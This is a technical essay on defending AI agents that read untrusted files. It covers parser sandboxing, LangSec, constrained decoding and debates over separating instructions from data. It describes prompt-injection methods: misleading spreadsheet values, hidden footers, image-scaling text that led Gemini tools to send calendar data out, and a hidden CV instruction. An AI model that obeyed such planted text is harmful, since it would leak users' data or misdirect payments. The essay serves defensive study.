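The specification defines most of this, including whether text is hidden, whether a footer belongs to the page, and how a number format changes a value. Prism's first component applies these rules directly to the file. For the budget, it outputs the displayed $1,000, and for the pump manual, it includes the footer with the pressure limit. The component takes about 0.5 ms per document on average, compared with 63 ms for markitdown.

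The specification doesn't fully determine where some text boxes appear on the page. In those cases, Prism's second component renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look and has a vision model read the results. Prism uses the text if the two readings agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they don't.

This takes about 12 seconds, so the average cost depends heavily on the format. About 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contain elements that may need rendering. For Word documents, that works out at roughly

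0.21 × 12 ≈ 2.5 seconds

on average. Almost every presentation needs rendering, so the figure of 0.5 ms says little about PowerPoint. Twelve seconds would annoy someone waiting for a chat assistant but is probably acceptable for an agent that processes invoices overnight.

Prism corrected all five scenarios and another 28 misleading files that Li then generated. The three models gave 84 wrong answers out of 84 when they received ordinary extracted text and none when they received Prism's text. The extra files show that Prism isn't tuned to a few examples, but all of them used mechanisms that its first component was built to handle, and an attacker would look for others.

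The first component doesn't yet cover chart text in Excel or the content channels of PowerPoint. In a separate test, it let through half-point text, which is too small for a person to read. Rendering might catch this because the vision model reads an image of the page, but Li hasn't tested that. The vision model could also follow visible text meant to change its reading order.

Developers who can't replace their extractor can use Prism to check its output. This mode suits coding agents, which choose their own tools. It flagged 5 of 193 benign documents (2.6%), and several of the five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. The documents came from a software library's test collection, so the rate could be different in a company's inbox. To reduce false alarms, the check ignores whole lines that only change places, so it can miss a reversed clause.

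PDFs are harder to check with a quick scan. The scanner that Liu and Ming built takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, but it raised a high-confidence warning about fonts in 6.81% of nearly 5,000 papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings by hand and found all 30 harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer look, not to block them.

Prism also assumes that the model should see only what Office shows by default. That is sensible for an invoice, but someone who asks for a summary of a presentation may want the speaker notes included. A developer could keep such text and label it as hidden, but the model would have to treat the label correctly.

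### Images that change when software shrinks them

A simpler defence is to turn every page into an image for the model to read, so that it starts from what a person sees. But Li estimates that text extraction is about a hundred times cheaper, and some services, including OpenAI's API, don't offer page images for Office files.

A person and a model can also see different versions of the same image, because software often shrinks a large image before passing it to a model. In the simplest method, shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, so the model receives only about 6% of the original pixels. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some of them more weight.

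Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an attacker can hide text in an image so that it becomes visible only when the image is scaled down. In a demonstration on Google's Gemini command-line tool, a harmless-looking image caused the model to send data from the user's calendar to an attacker. The demonstration depended on a connection to the automation service Zapier, whose default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. The attack also worked on several other products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's service for developers, users saw the original image while the model received the smaller one.

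Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is necessary, the product should show the user exactly what the model receives. A preview is useful in a chat window, but nobody is there to see it when an agent starts work on an incoming email. The agent's operator can still reject oversized images automatically.

Trail of Bits considers it more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. Requiring confirmation would also help with the budget spreadsheet. If the agent must ask before transferring $1,000,000, a manager who approved $1,000 can see that something is wrong, provided the request goes to that manager and states the amount.

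## Isolating the parser: from Chromium's Rule of 2 to agent sandboxes

An approval step can catch a wrong payment, but it can't stop a file from taking over the parser, because the takeover happens before the agent proposes a payment. Browser developers have worked on this problem for much longer than agent developers, because a browser opens strangers' images, fonts and videos on nearly every page.

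Under *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, code may combine at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. Chromium's security team generally rejects new features that have all three. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

The Rule of 2 defines its terms broadly. Input is untrustworthy if it comes from a stranger or if its grammar isn't trivial, and Chromium considers very few grammars trivial. Unsafe languages are those without memory safety, mainly C and C++. High privilege includes the rights of an ordinary user account, because a program with those rights can do anything its user can.

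Chromium's Rule of 2 mainly guards against memory corruption. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to it. A Python extractor that an agent runs with an employee's full rights satisfies the rule, because Python is memory-safe. Yet the flaws in Unstructured and pdfminer.six could let an attacker run code without any memory corruption. An agent's operator should therefore lower a parser's privileges even if it is written in a memory-safe language.

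A parser can also be memory-unsafe when programmers call it from a memory-safe language. Chromium doesn't count Android's BitmapFactory as memory-safe because the code behind its Java interface is C++. The same reasoning applies to Python's Pillow, which relied on the C library libwebp.

A developer whose code has all three properties must remove one. Chromium allows complex input at high privilege if cryptography proves that the input comes from a company Chromium trusts. This rarely helps an agent that reads invoices, since a known supplier may have forwarded somebody else's file or lost control of its email account. The agent's developer usually has to lower the parser's privileges, change the language it is written in, or simplify its input.

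### Lowering the parser's privileges

The simplest step is to run the parser in a separate process. The operating system keeps the memory of different processes apart, so a hijacked parser can't directly read the main program's memory. But the new process normally has the same access to files and the network as the main program, so developers also restrict its system calls, the requests it makes to the kernel.

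The default system-call filters for containers, a common way of separating programs on Linux, mostly block obscure or administrative calls, according to *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024). They still let a program open files and use the network, so developers have to restrict these in other ways. Even a strict filter wouldn't have stopped the Pixel 9 attack, because the filter still passes allowed calls to the host's kernel, where a flaw can give the attacker control of the whole machine.

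gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. A component called the Sentry intercepts the parser's system calls and carries out most of them itself. If the parser asks for a file on the host, the Sentry passes the request to another component, the Gofer, which checks it and fetches the data. The Sentry itself can't open files, make network connections or start programs on the host. It is also much smaller than the Linux kernel and written in Go, a memory-safe language.

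A Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026 showed the benefit of this arrangement. The flaw was in the kernel's cryptography interface and let any user of a machine gain full control of it. Dangerzone, a program that converts suspicious documents for journalists, runs its converter inside gVisor. Dangerzone's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) reports that its developers tried the published exploit in their sandbox and it failed, because gVisor doesn't implement the vulnerable interface. This is only one flaw, but it is the kind gVisor is meant to prevent sandboxed code from reaching, since it was in the real kernel behind the sandbox.

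A virtual machine goes further by giving the parser its own complete kernel. To escape, an attacker must find a flaw in the software that simulates the machine's hardware, or in the host's support for virtualisation. Amazon's Firecracker keeps that software small by leaving out old devices and other features that cloud services don't need. Métaireau and colleagues call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. Dangerzone had tried them, but supporting them on several operating systems took too much maintenance.

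RLBox, a framework for isolating libraries, keeps the parser in the same process but confines it to its own region of memory. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Firefox uses it with WebAssembly, a compiled-code format designed for browsers. A hijacked font library can then change only the memory set aside for it.

A sandboxed library can still return false values. If it reports processing more bytes than the buffer holds, and Firefox uses that number without checking it, an attacker can corrupt Firefox's own memory. RLBox therefore marks all data from the library as tainted, and the compiler reports an error where a programmer uses a tainted value without a required check. For six libraries, RLBox identified 100 places that needed a check, which programmers covered with 35 different checks of a few lines each.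 Sandboxing a library took a little over two days on average.

### What isolation costs

Narayan and colleagues tested the six libraries with two research versions of RLBox, one using separate processes and the other using Native Client, an older Google technique for isolating code within a process. They measured WebAssembly separately, on the first font library that Firefox shipped this way. Tan and He (2021) report gVisor results from the payments company Ant Group in *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*. The Firecracker figures come from *Firecracker* by Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon (2020).

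| Method | Tested on | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes with a system-call filter | Six libraries in Firefox | Pages load 13% more slowly |
| Native Client, in the same process | The same six libraries | Pages load 3% more slowly |
| WebAssembly, in the same process | One font library in Firefox | 85% overhead on the library's code |
| gVisor | Ant Group's applications | Under 1% for 70% of them, under 3% for another 25% |
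| Firecracker | Small virtual machines | Under 125 ms to start, under 5 MB of extra memory each |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each is for a different kind of work. The 85% figure applies to one rarely used library, and Narayan and colleagues say users wouldn't notice it. Ant Group's engineers put a lot of effort into tuning gVisor before they reached their low overheads.

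Browsers are also an unusually hard case. Firefox and its image decoder call each other repeatedly while an image downloads, and each call has to cross the boundary between them. With separate processes and ordinary synchronisation, one crossing took 7.4 microseconds, compared with 0.02 for a normal function call. A simple version built this way slowed page loads by 167%. An agent can send the parser a whole file and get the text back in a single exchange, so crossing time hardly matters.

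With gVisor, the cost depends on how often the parser makes a system call. Tan and He measured the simplest call at 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 830 under one version of gVisor. If a parser made 10,000 such calls for a document, the extra time would be

10,000 × (830 − 62) ns ≈ 7.7 ms.

Calls that involve files take longer because some of them go through the Gofer. But according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure computation runs at full speed, and decoding an image is mostly computation. Speed is therefore rarely a good reason to run an agent's parser without a sandbox.

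Compatibility and hosting may matter more. gVisor's developers acknowledge that some Linux programs won't run in its sandbox. They also argue that small virtual machines need physical servers, while gVisor runs inside the ordinary virtual machines that most companies rent. They are comparing a competitor with their own product, but the difference in price could determine which one a small company chooses.

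### Replacing C and C++ parsers

Chrome used to process fonts with FreeType, a C library, on Android, ChromeOS and Linux. Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw (2025), in *Memory safety for web fonts*, explain why Google replaced it with Skrifa, a library written in Rust. Keeping up with the FreeType bugs that fuzzing found took at least a quarter of one engineer's time. Fuzzing also missed bugs, because a font file contains many tables that have to agree with each other, and random changes usually produce a file that the parser rejects early. One serious flaw in the code for colour fonts took more than 10 months to find.

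Google has fuzzed Skrifa continuously since June 2024 and by March 2025 had found 39 bugs, none of them critical for security. Some produced wrong shapes, and others could stop the program in a controlled way. This is better evidence for Rust than finding no bugs would be, because it shows that the programmers still made mistakes but the mistakes did less damage. However, nine months is short compared with FreeType's history.

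Skrifa still contains some risky operations. To avoid copying data, it has to treat raw bytes as structured values, which Rust's normal rules don't allow. Röttsches and colleagues leave this to a small, widely used library instead of doing it in many places in their own code. Chromium's rule serves the same purpose by requiring unsafe code inside a safe language to be small, documented, and reachable only through a safe interface.

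In August 2025 Chromium also switched to a PNG decoder written in Rust on all platforms. *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026) compares this decoder with libpng, the standard C library, on 2,848 images. On a desktop processor, the Rust decoder averaged 410.8 million pixels per second and libpng 218.5 million. These are the Rust project's own tests, and Chromium's previous decoder was faster than standard libpng. But Chromium wouldn't have accepted a slower replacement, so a PNG parser can be safe without being slow.

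The decoder also opens many files that break the PNG rules, because other decoders do. This makes it easy to switch from them, but LangSec's supporters object to this kind of tolerance. Rust prevents the handling of malformed files from corrupting memory, but it can't ensure that a person and a model get the same picture.

Such rewrites help an agent's operator only if the agent's software uses them. Chrome's new PNG decoder, for example, does not protect a Python program that opens images with Pillow.

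### Dangerzone: turning a document into pixels

Chromium also recommends converting complex input into a format simple enough for a program to parse safely. For example, a process with few privileges decodes a PNG and passes on only the image's size, its raw pixels and a little information about how to interpret them. If an attacker uses a malicious PNG to take over the decoder, they still have to send data to the next program in this simple format.

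Dangerzone parses whole documents in a sandbox without network access. The main program passes the suspicious file's bytes to the sandbox without opening the file. Inside the sandbox, ordinary software such as LibreOffice renders each page. The sandbox sends back only pixels, and the main program builds a new PDF from them.

The sandbox could in principle build the PDF itself, which would be simpler. But a document may have taken over the sandbox, as the developers explained in a talk at FOSDEM (2025), a conference on open-source software, and the main program would then receive a PDF written by the attacker. Pixels are much easier to check. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, with one byte each for red, green and blue, so the main program should receive

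1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes.

It can reject anything longer or shorter. This check is close to LangSec's ideal of a full recogniser and requires one multiplication and an upper limit on the page size.

Besides malware, the conversion removes formulas from spreadsheets and macros from Word documents, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists*. It also removes metadata, which protects a source whose photo records where they took it. Reporters Without Borders' *Securely opening suspicious documents with Dangerzone* warns that an investigator may need this metadata and should keep the original. Dangerzone doesn't process audio, video or ZIP files. Anything visible survives, including the tiny dots some printers add that identify the printer.

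For an agent that reads invoices, most of these losses are acceptable. They may even help, because a model that receives only the rendered pages gets the displayed $1,000 rather than the stored 1,000,000. But an agent that checks a budget's formulas needs the original spreadsheet.

Dangerzone is designed to produce a PDF that is safe to open, but it doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. An attacker who has taken over LibreOffice inside the sandbox can output pixels showing any page they like, and the main program will accept the page if it has the right size. Instructions written as ordinary visible text in the original document also survive the conversion.

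The software inside the sandbox still needs updates, because an attacker who exploits it has only the sandbox left to escape. Dangerzone used to ship the converter with the main program, so an urgent fix required testing a full release on every operating system. Since version 0.10.0, users can receive a new converter separately. Agent operators could do the same with a container that holds only parsers.

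### One file per sandbox

An operator's control over isolation depends on where parsing happens. A customer who sends PDFs to OpenAI or Anthropic has to rely on the provider's isolation, while an operator who runs the parser can choose the sandbox. If a model opens files through a shell, it matters what else is on that machine and how long the machine keeps running.

Suppose a company's agent receives 200 invoices a day and one of them takes over the PDF parser. The company could open each invoice in a new sandbox or use one session all day.

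| | New sandbox for each file | One session for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Files the parser can read | The hostile invoice | Up to 200 invoices |
| Text it can falsify | That invoice's text | Text from any invoice in the session |
| Network access | None | Whatever the agent's tools need |
| Credentials within reach | None | Any stored in the session |
| Lifetime | Until the text comes out | All day |

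With separate sandboxes, the attacker gains little. They can make the parser return false text for their own invoice, but they could have put that text in the invoice anyway. They may still be able to hide something from a person who opens the original, or waste computing time until a limit stops the process.

In the shared session, the attacker can read other suppliers' prices and replace their bank account numbers in the extracted text. A sandbox that keeps the attacker away from the host doesn't protect this data, because the data is inside the sandbox too. gVisor's performance guide makes the same point about databases, where an attacker may not need to break out.

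At Firecracker's published speed, starting 200 small virtual machines takes at most

200 × 0.125 s = 25 seconds

over the whole day, plus the time to load the parser in each. The company would need a very good reason to share one session to save that.

Firefox's developers reached a similar conclusion about libraries. Narayan and colleagues argue that when libraries share a sandbox, an attacker who exploits the weakest one gains the powers of the most capable one. Firefox therefore creates a new sandbox for each font of the type it isolates. Their research version also gave each audio and video file its own sandbox, but doing this for every image added too much overhead, so images of the same type from the same source shared one. This overhead should matter less for an invoice agent, which rarely has to open dozens of files within a second, as a browser may when it loads a page's images.

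The parser's output needs as much care as the sandbox. Plain text with a length limit is a better choice than a pickle file, which could carry the attack into the agent's main process. File names also need checking. According to Chromium's guidance, a file path remains untrustworthy after parsing because it may still point outside its folder, as in the Unstructured flaw.

Some jobs, such as comparing an invoice with a purchase order, need several files at once. The operator can still parse each file separately and give the agent only the extracted text. This isolates the files from each other during parsing, but the model still reads an outsider's text alongside the company's own.

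Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that sandboxes made for agents have had their own security flaws. An operator should therefore also keep unnecessary files and credentials out of the sandbox.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Isolating the parser doesn't protect an agent whose model follows an instruction in the extracted text. For that problem, Meta proposed a rule modelled on Chromium's. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

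- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta presents this as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Only the property about input is the same in both rules. Chromium's rule includes the programming language because a safer language prevents most memory corruption, but Meta's has no equivalent because nobody can yet build a model immune to prompt injection. Chromium's high privilege roughly corresponds to two properties in Meta's rule, access to valuable things and the ability to act. Separating these two is useful because an agent that reads private data but can't send anything is less dangerous than one that can do both.

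The rules also apply to different things. Chromium's covers a piece of code, whose language is fixed. Meta's covers a session, during which an agent's properties can change. For example, an agent might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may have read a hostile instruction by then, but it can no longer send private data anywhere.

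The invoice agent has all three of the properties Meta lists. It reads strangers' PDFs, has access to the company's payment records, and can add rows to them. The company could accept invoices only from trusted senders, but new suppliers would then have to wait for someone to approve them. Letting the agent prepare each entry for a person to approve is more practical. Meta warns that people may approve such requests without reading them, which seems likely with 200 invoices a day.

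Approval also works only if a compromised parser can't bypass it. Suppose an agent can read invoices and payment records, but its tools can't send anything without approval, so it satisfies Meta's rule. Its PDF parser is a C++ library that runs on an employee's laptop with the employee's permissions. An attacker who takes over the library with a malicious PDF can read the records and send them out over the laptop's connection, without going through the model or the agent's tools. Meta's rule doesn't prevent this because it restricts what the agent may do, and the attacker's code runs outside the agent.

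An agent that opens strangers' files therefore has to satisfy Chromium's rule for its parsers and Meta's rule for its model. Even together, the rules don't protect against a false number in a valid spreadsheet. Meta says its rule may not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, but a wrong figure isn't minor if the agent can make payments.

### Where developers find advice about parsers

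Meta's post shows how easily advice about agents can overlook parsers. It describes untrusted input as text that enters the model's context window. Its main example is an email assistant, but it doesn't discuss the software that opens the attachments. Its list of threats that require other measures includes spam, hallucinations and excessive privileges, but not parser flaws. The post does recommend giving software only the privileges it needs, which would cover a PDF library if the reader thinks of the library as part of the agent.

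Parts of the software industry already guard against attacks on parsers. Chromium's Rule of 2 is mostly about parsers, and Métaireau and colleagues note that Google uses gVisor when it scans Gmail attachments for viruses. Pandoc's maintainers and Red Hat also recommend sandboxes for converting some untrusted documents.

But this advice is in the documentation for browsers, sandboxes and individual converters. A developer who installs a chat interface has little reason to read any of it, and may not know which extractors the interface contains. Developers of agent frameworks know which extractors they include and could run them in a sandbox by default.

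## Should a language model be treated as a parser?

The model in an invoice agent turns the text of a PDF into a payment request, much as a parser turns the file's bytes into text. If the comparison holds, LangSec's advice should apply to the model as well as to the PDF library in front of it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The model takes input that an outsider controls, and its output drives actions.
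2. LangSec requires developers to define the language of such input, and a recogniser to check all of it before the program acts.
3. Natural language offers neither a complete definition nor a recogniser.
4. Prompt injection is therefore a failure of input recognition.

Momot and colleagues use the term "insufficient recognition" for checks that can't confirm what a program assumes about its input. The developer of an invoice agent assumes that an attachment contains facts about a bill and no instructions to the model, but no code confirms this.

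The 2025 paper *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* shows why the third step is hard to avoid. It represents the usual arrangement as F(p||d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and || denotes joining p and d into one string. Any text can go into d, so a recogniser for d would have to accept everything.

O'Connor (2026) argues in *CBCL* that deciding whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm requires solving undecidable problems. That may be true if a message can set off arbitrary code. But a model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so its possible inputs form a finite language, which has a recogniser in principle. The practical obstacle is that nobody can define which inputs are harmful. For example, "Please pay the account below by Friday" is both a normal sentence in an invoice and an instruction.

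The fourth step needs a qualification. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) distinguishes flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it. A buggy image decoder has a processing flaw. In a forwarding flaw, a program passes untrusted text to another system, which handles the text correctly but should never have taken instructions from its source. A model that obeys a sentence in an invoice is doing what its developers trained it to do, so prompt injection looks more like a forwarding flaw than a parser bug. LangSec is still relevant because Poll traces both kinds of flaw partly to input languages with too much expressive power. But the usual remedy for a forwarding flaw is a narrower interface between the two systems, and a better parser won't help much. Poll also warns against building commands by joining strings, which is how developers build most prompts.

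### A narrower claim about outputs and tools

von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), claim less than their title suggests. They don't propose a grammar for everything a model reads. Their subject is what comes out of the model, either as structured output (a reply in a fixed format such as JSON) or as a tool call.

A language model's structured output has to be parsed, and according to von Hippel and Miyazono, developers usually extend the parsers piecemeal and run them next to the main application without a sandbox. An attacker who can influence the model's output may be able to exploit a flaw in the parser that reads it. Von Hippel and Miyazono also want software that enforces policies on tool calls, such as never letting a database tool delete data or limiting a weather tool to 100 queries per second.

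To show how common these features are, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap, so roughly half of requests involved at least one. The slides for the talk describe these figures as shares of AI products, which the data can't support because it covers only requests at one provider.

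The paper also reports a survey of five founders of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or specialised languages, and four expressed security concerns. Only one had developed a custom parser, so the survey is weak support for a warning about improvised parsers. The paper describes the sample as "anecdotal at best".

Their main point doesn't depend on these numbers. If a stranger's document can influence a model's output, that output is untrustworthy input for whatever reads it next. The parser that reads the model's output is therefore part of the attack surface, just like the parser that reads the document before the model does.

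### Constrained decoding

Developers often get JSON from a model by asking for it in the prompt and then checking whether the reply parses. Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from producing output that breaks the grammar.

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks a token. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes how constrained decoding intervenes before the pick: it sets the score of every token the grammar forbids at that point to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to one again. *GrammarRL* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

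new probability of an allowed token = its old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens.

Suppose the invoice agent may answer only APPROVE or HOLD, and each word is one token. The model gives APPROVE a probability of 0.06 and HOLD 0.04. The other 0.90 goes to tokens that would begin some other answer, perhaps that the scan is unreadable. With the grammar switched on, APPROVE gets

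0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6.

The agent will now approve the invoice more often than not, although the model originally favoured neither answer. The output is always valid, so the developer can't tell from it that anything was wrong. In this case the grammar should have included a third answer for invoices the model can't assess.

Commercial providers already let developers restrict output to JSON or to a context-free grammar, according to *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025). The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) identifies the tokens a grammar forbids up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for complex programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON that must follow a schema. With it, models generate text nearly as fast as they do without a grammar.

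The guarantee can fail when output has a length limit, because many decoders check only that the text so far could still become valid. A model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, leaving a fragment that no parser should accept. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating in advance an upper bound on how far each state is from a complete string. The decoder uses these bounds to drop continuations that won't finish within the limit, and every output it returns is valid.

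A grammar for tool calls can restrict values as well as syntax. It can list the tools the agent may use, or the bank accounts of approved suppliers, so that the model can't name any other account. But it can't make the model choose the right supplier from the list. Fields that accept free text are hard to restrict. A valid JSON string can contain a database command or a file path, so the program that uses the string still has to check it.

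### CBCL: a grammar for messages between agents

Constrained decoding restricts what one model writes. CBCL, the agent language from the 2026 LangSec workshop, restricts what agents can send each other. Every message is a nested list in brackets, for example:

(tell @payments "Invoice 1042 is approved")

The language has eight core message types, including "tell" and "ask". Agents can add a dialect, a named set of new message types that a template translates into the core ones. A dialect's definition is itself a CBCL message, so the same parser reads it, and an agent installs it only if it passes three rules:

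- Templates can't refer to themselves, directly or through each other.
- Each dialect must declare limits on its use of resources, such as at most 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters of expanded text.
- No dialect can redefine a core message type.

Adding dialects could have made the language no longer deterministic context-free, because combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that isn't. CBCL avoids this by requiring every message in a dialect to start with a wrapper that names the dialect, so the parser can select the right grammar before it reads the rest.

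O'Connor proved these properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, with 176 theorems in about 5,400 lines. The proofs show that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the messages in the grammar. The faster Rust version has no such proof, but O'Connor tests it against a parser extracted from the Lean code. The Rust version processes a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds, so performance is no reason to skip the checks.

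CBCL is about as close as anyone has come to applying LangSec to AI agents, but it works only for the part of the message that has a formal grammar, which excludes the sentence in quotation marks. It can confirm that the example above is a well-formed "tell" message, but not that the invoice was approved or that the string is free of instructions to the model that reads it.

O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses the parser-level weakness underlying prompt injection because its parser always keeps instructions separate from data. That separation is lost once the agent passes the string to a language model, which treats it like any other text. O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement" and leaves the agents' actions and tools out of scope. CBCL's templates also can't add up invoice items, so ordinary code has to check the total.

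### What counts as an injection

The argument that prompt injection is a recognition failure would be easier to test with a formal definition of injection. Alata and Gimenez provide one for commands such as database queries in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*. They point out that Dullien's account of weird machines doesn't fit these attacks well, because the program that builds the query and the database that runs it may both behave exactly as their developers intended.

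Alata and Gimenez define a malicious injection in terms of a template, which is a command with one or more blanks for somebody else's text. The developer has an intent for each blank, which they represent as a symbol, or a sequence of symbols, in the command language's grammar. An injection is malicious if it fits the blank but doesn't match the developer's intent for it.

A language of sums is enough to show this. In it, 5, 5 + 3 and 5 + 3 + 4 are all valid. A developer writes "5 + _" and expects a single number in the blank. If p is the text before the blank, s the text after it and L the language, the strings that fit are

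F = {w : pws is in L},

and the strings the developer expects are

E = {w : the intended symbol can produce w}.

The template is safe if the intended symbol fits in the blank and F = E. Here E contains only single numbers, but F also contains 3 + 4, because 5 + 3 + 4 is a valid sum, so the template is unsafe. The same template would be safe if the developer had meant to accept any sum.

Alata and Gimenez then ask whether an algorithm can check one template against a known intent, and whether it can check that a grammar makes every template safe. The table gives their results for intents of one symbol.

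| Command language | Can an algorithm check one template? | Is every template safe, with one blank? | With two or more blanks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | An algorithm can decide | An algorithm can decide |
| Infinite regular | Yes | Never | Never |
| Infinite deterministic context-free | Yes, for the usual LR(k) grammars | No general algorithm | Never |
| Infinite context-free | Not in general | No general algorithm | Never |

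These results complicate LangSec's preference for simple languages. The language of sums is regular, yet no grammar for it can make every template safe. Some context-free languages are safer, at least when a template has only one blank. If each rule of a grammar begins and ends with delimiters that appear nowhere else, an attacker can't extend the expected text without breaking the syntax. Alata and Gimenez acknowledge that such delimiters would be too cumbersome for mainstream languages, but they could suit a small language for agents' commands.

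The results don't carry over to natural language in any useful way. The definitions assume a context-free language with a reference grammar whose structure closely follows meaning, and prompts have no such grammar. If every string is a valid prompt and the developer expects any text in the blank, then F and E are both the set of all strings. The template "Summarise this invoice: _" then counts as safe, even if the model follows any instructions in the invoice. A narrower intent, such as "text without instructions to the model", doesn't correspond to any symbol in a known grammar.

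The negative results don't help either. A context-free grammar for English would let a writer repeat the word "very" any number of times. This is an infinite regular pattern, so English would fail the test for every template. But the failure would only show that a stranger could write "very very" where the developer expected "very", which isn't a practical concern.

The theorems apply to the commands an agent builds from a model's output. For example, when the model supplies a name for a database query, the query language has a grammar and the developer has a definite intent for what goes in the name's place. This supports von Hippel and Miyazono's narrow claim, but not the broader argument about everything a model reads.

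### The objection from the UK's cyber security agency

The UK National Cyber Security Centre published the strongest objection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that comparing prompt injection to attacks on databases is dangerous because it makes people expect a similar fix.

SQL is the standard language for database queries, and parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command, whatever the value contains. This works because a database treats commands and data differently.

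According to David C, a language model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no internal boundary between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. In one example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to favour their instructions, but these measures are attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. They reduce the number of successful attacks but don't rule them out.

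On this view, a better input grammar wouldn't solve the problem, even if someone could write one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about validation, since a valid input can still carry hostile instructions. It adds that even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough, because false data can end up in a tool call without the model following any hostile instruction. The $1,000 budget that an extractor reported as $1,000,000 would cause this kind of error.

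David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but the operator of a model has to assume the risk will remain. David C advises putting deterministic safeguards around the model and lowering its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger. Operators should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

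### Can a model have an internal boundary?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the objection into a theorem. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. The best possible error rate for telling from a representation whether its source was trusted is

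(1 − TV) / 2,

if both sources are equally likely. TV measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.9 the error is 5%, and it reaches zero only without any overlap. The untrusted text also feeds into the calculation that selects a tool call, and training can cover only a finite number of the ways to word or encode a message. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that rewording a stranger's text, without changing its meaning, never changes what the model authorises.

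The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Finite training doesn't prove that a model will handle every wording correctly, but that doesn't mean the model must fail on one, as the last step of the proof assumes. A model that obeyed every injected command, however worded, would also satisfy the theorem's property, so the property is not quite the same as the absence of prompt injection. In a small test from the same work, two models resisted all five attacks. The work does give good reasons not to rely on training for a guarantee, which is also what David C recommends.

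The theorem also does not rule out other designs, such as models with separate channels for trusted and untrusted text. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a model that is a step toward this. The application labels every token with its source: the operator, the model's own earlier output, the user, or outside material. The labels become part of each token's representation, and a learned adjustment reduces the model's attention to outside material while it writes. On four sets of prompt injections, attacks almost never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model withstood attacks optimised with full access to its internals.

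This is the most direct challenge to the claim that models can't have a boundary, and it fits David C's wording, which refers to "current" models. But the boundary is learned, and the model must still read an invoice to use it, so a near-zero attack success rate doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. The labels also have to be correct, and with Microsoft's trigger payloads, an application would first have to separate the email's content from the maker's directions. Even a correct label only identifies where a bank account number came from and doesn't establish whether it is the supplier's.

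For most agents in use, it makes sense to treat the model as a parser that an outsider may control, but not to expect an input grammar to prevent that control. Developers can apply LangSec's methods to the model's output, because they can define a language for it. The invoice agent's payment request, for example, can follow a strict grammar with fields for the supplier, amount and invoice number. A recogniser checks the format, and ordinary code looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records and compares the amount with the purchase order. These checks would stop a request to pay a stranger's account, whether it came from an injected instruction or a hijacked PDF library. They wouldn't catch a real supplier billing for goods that never arrived, because the supplier, account and amount would all match.

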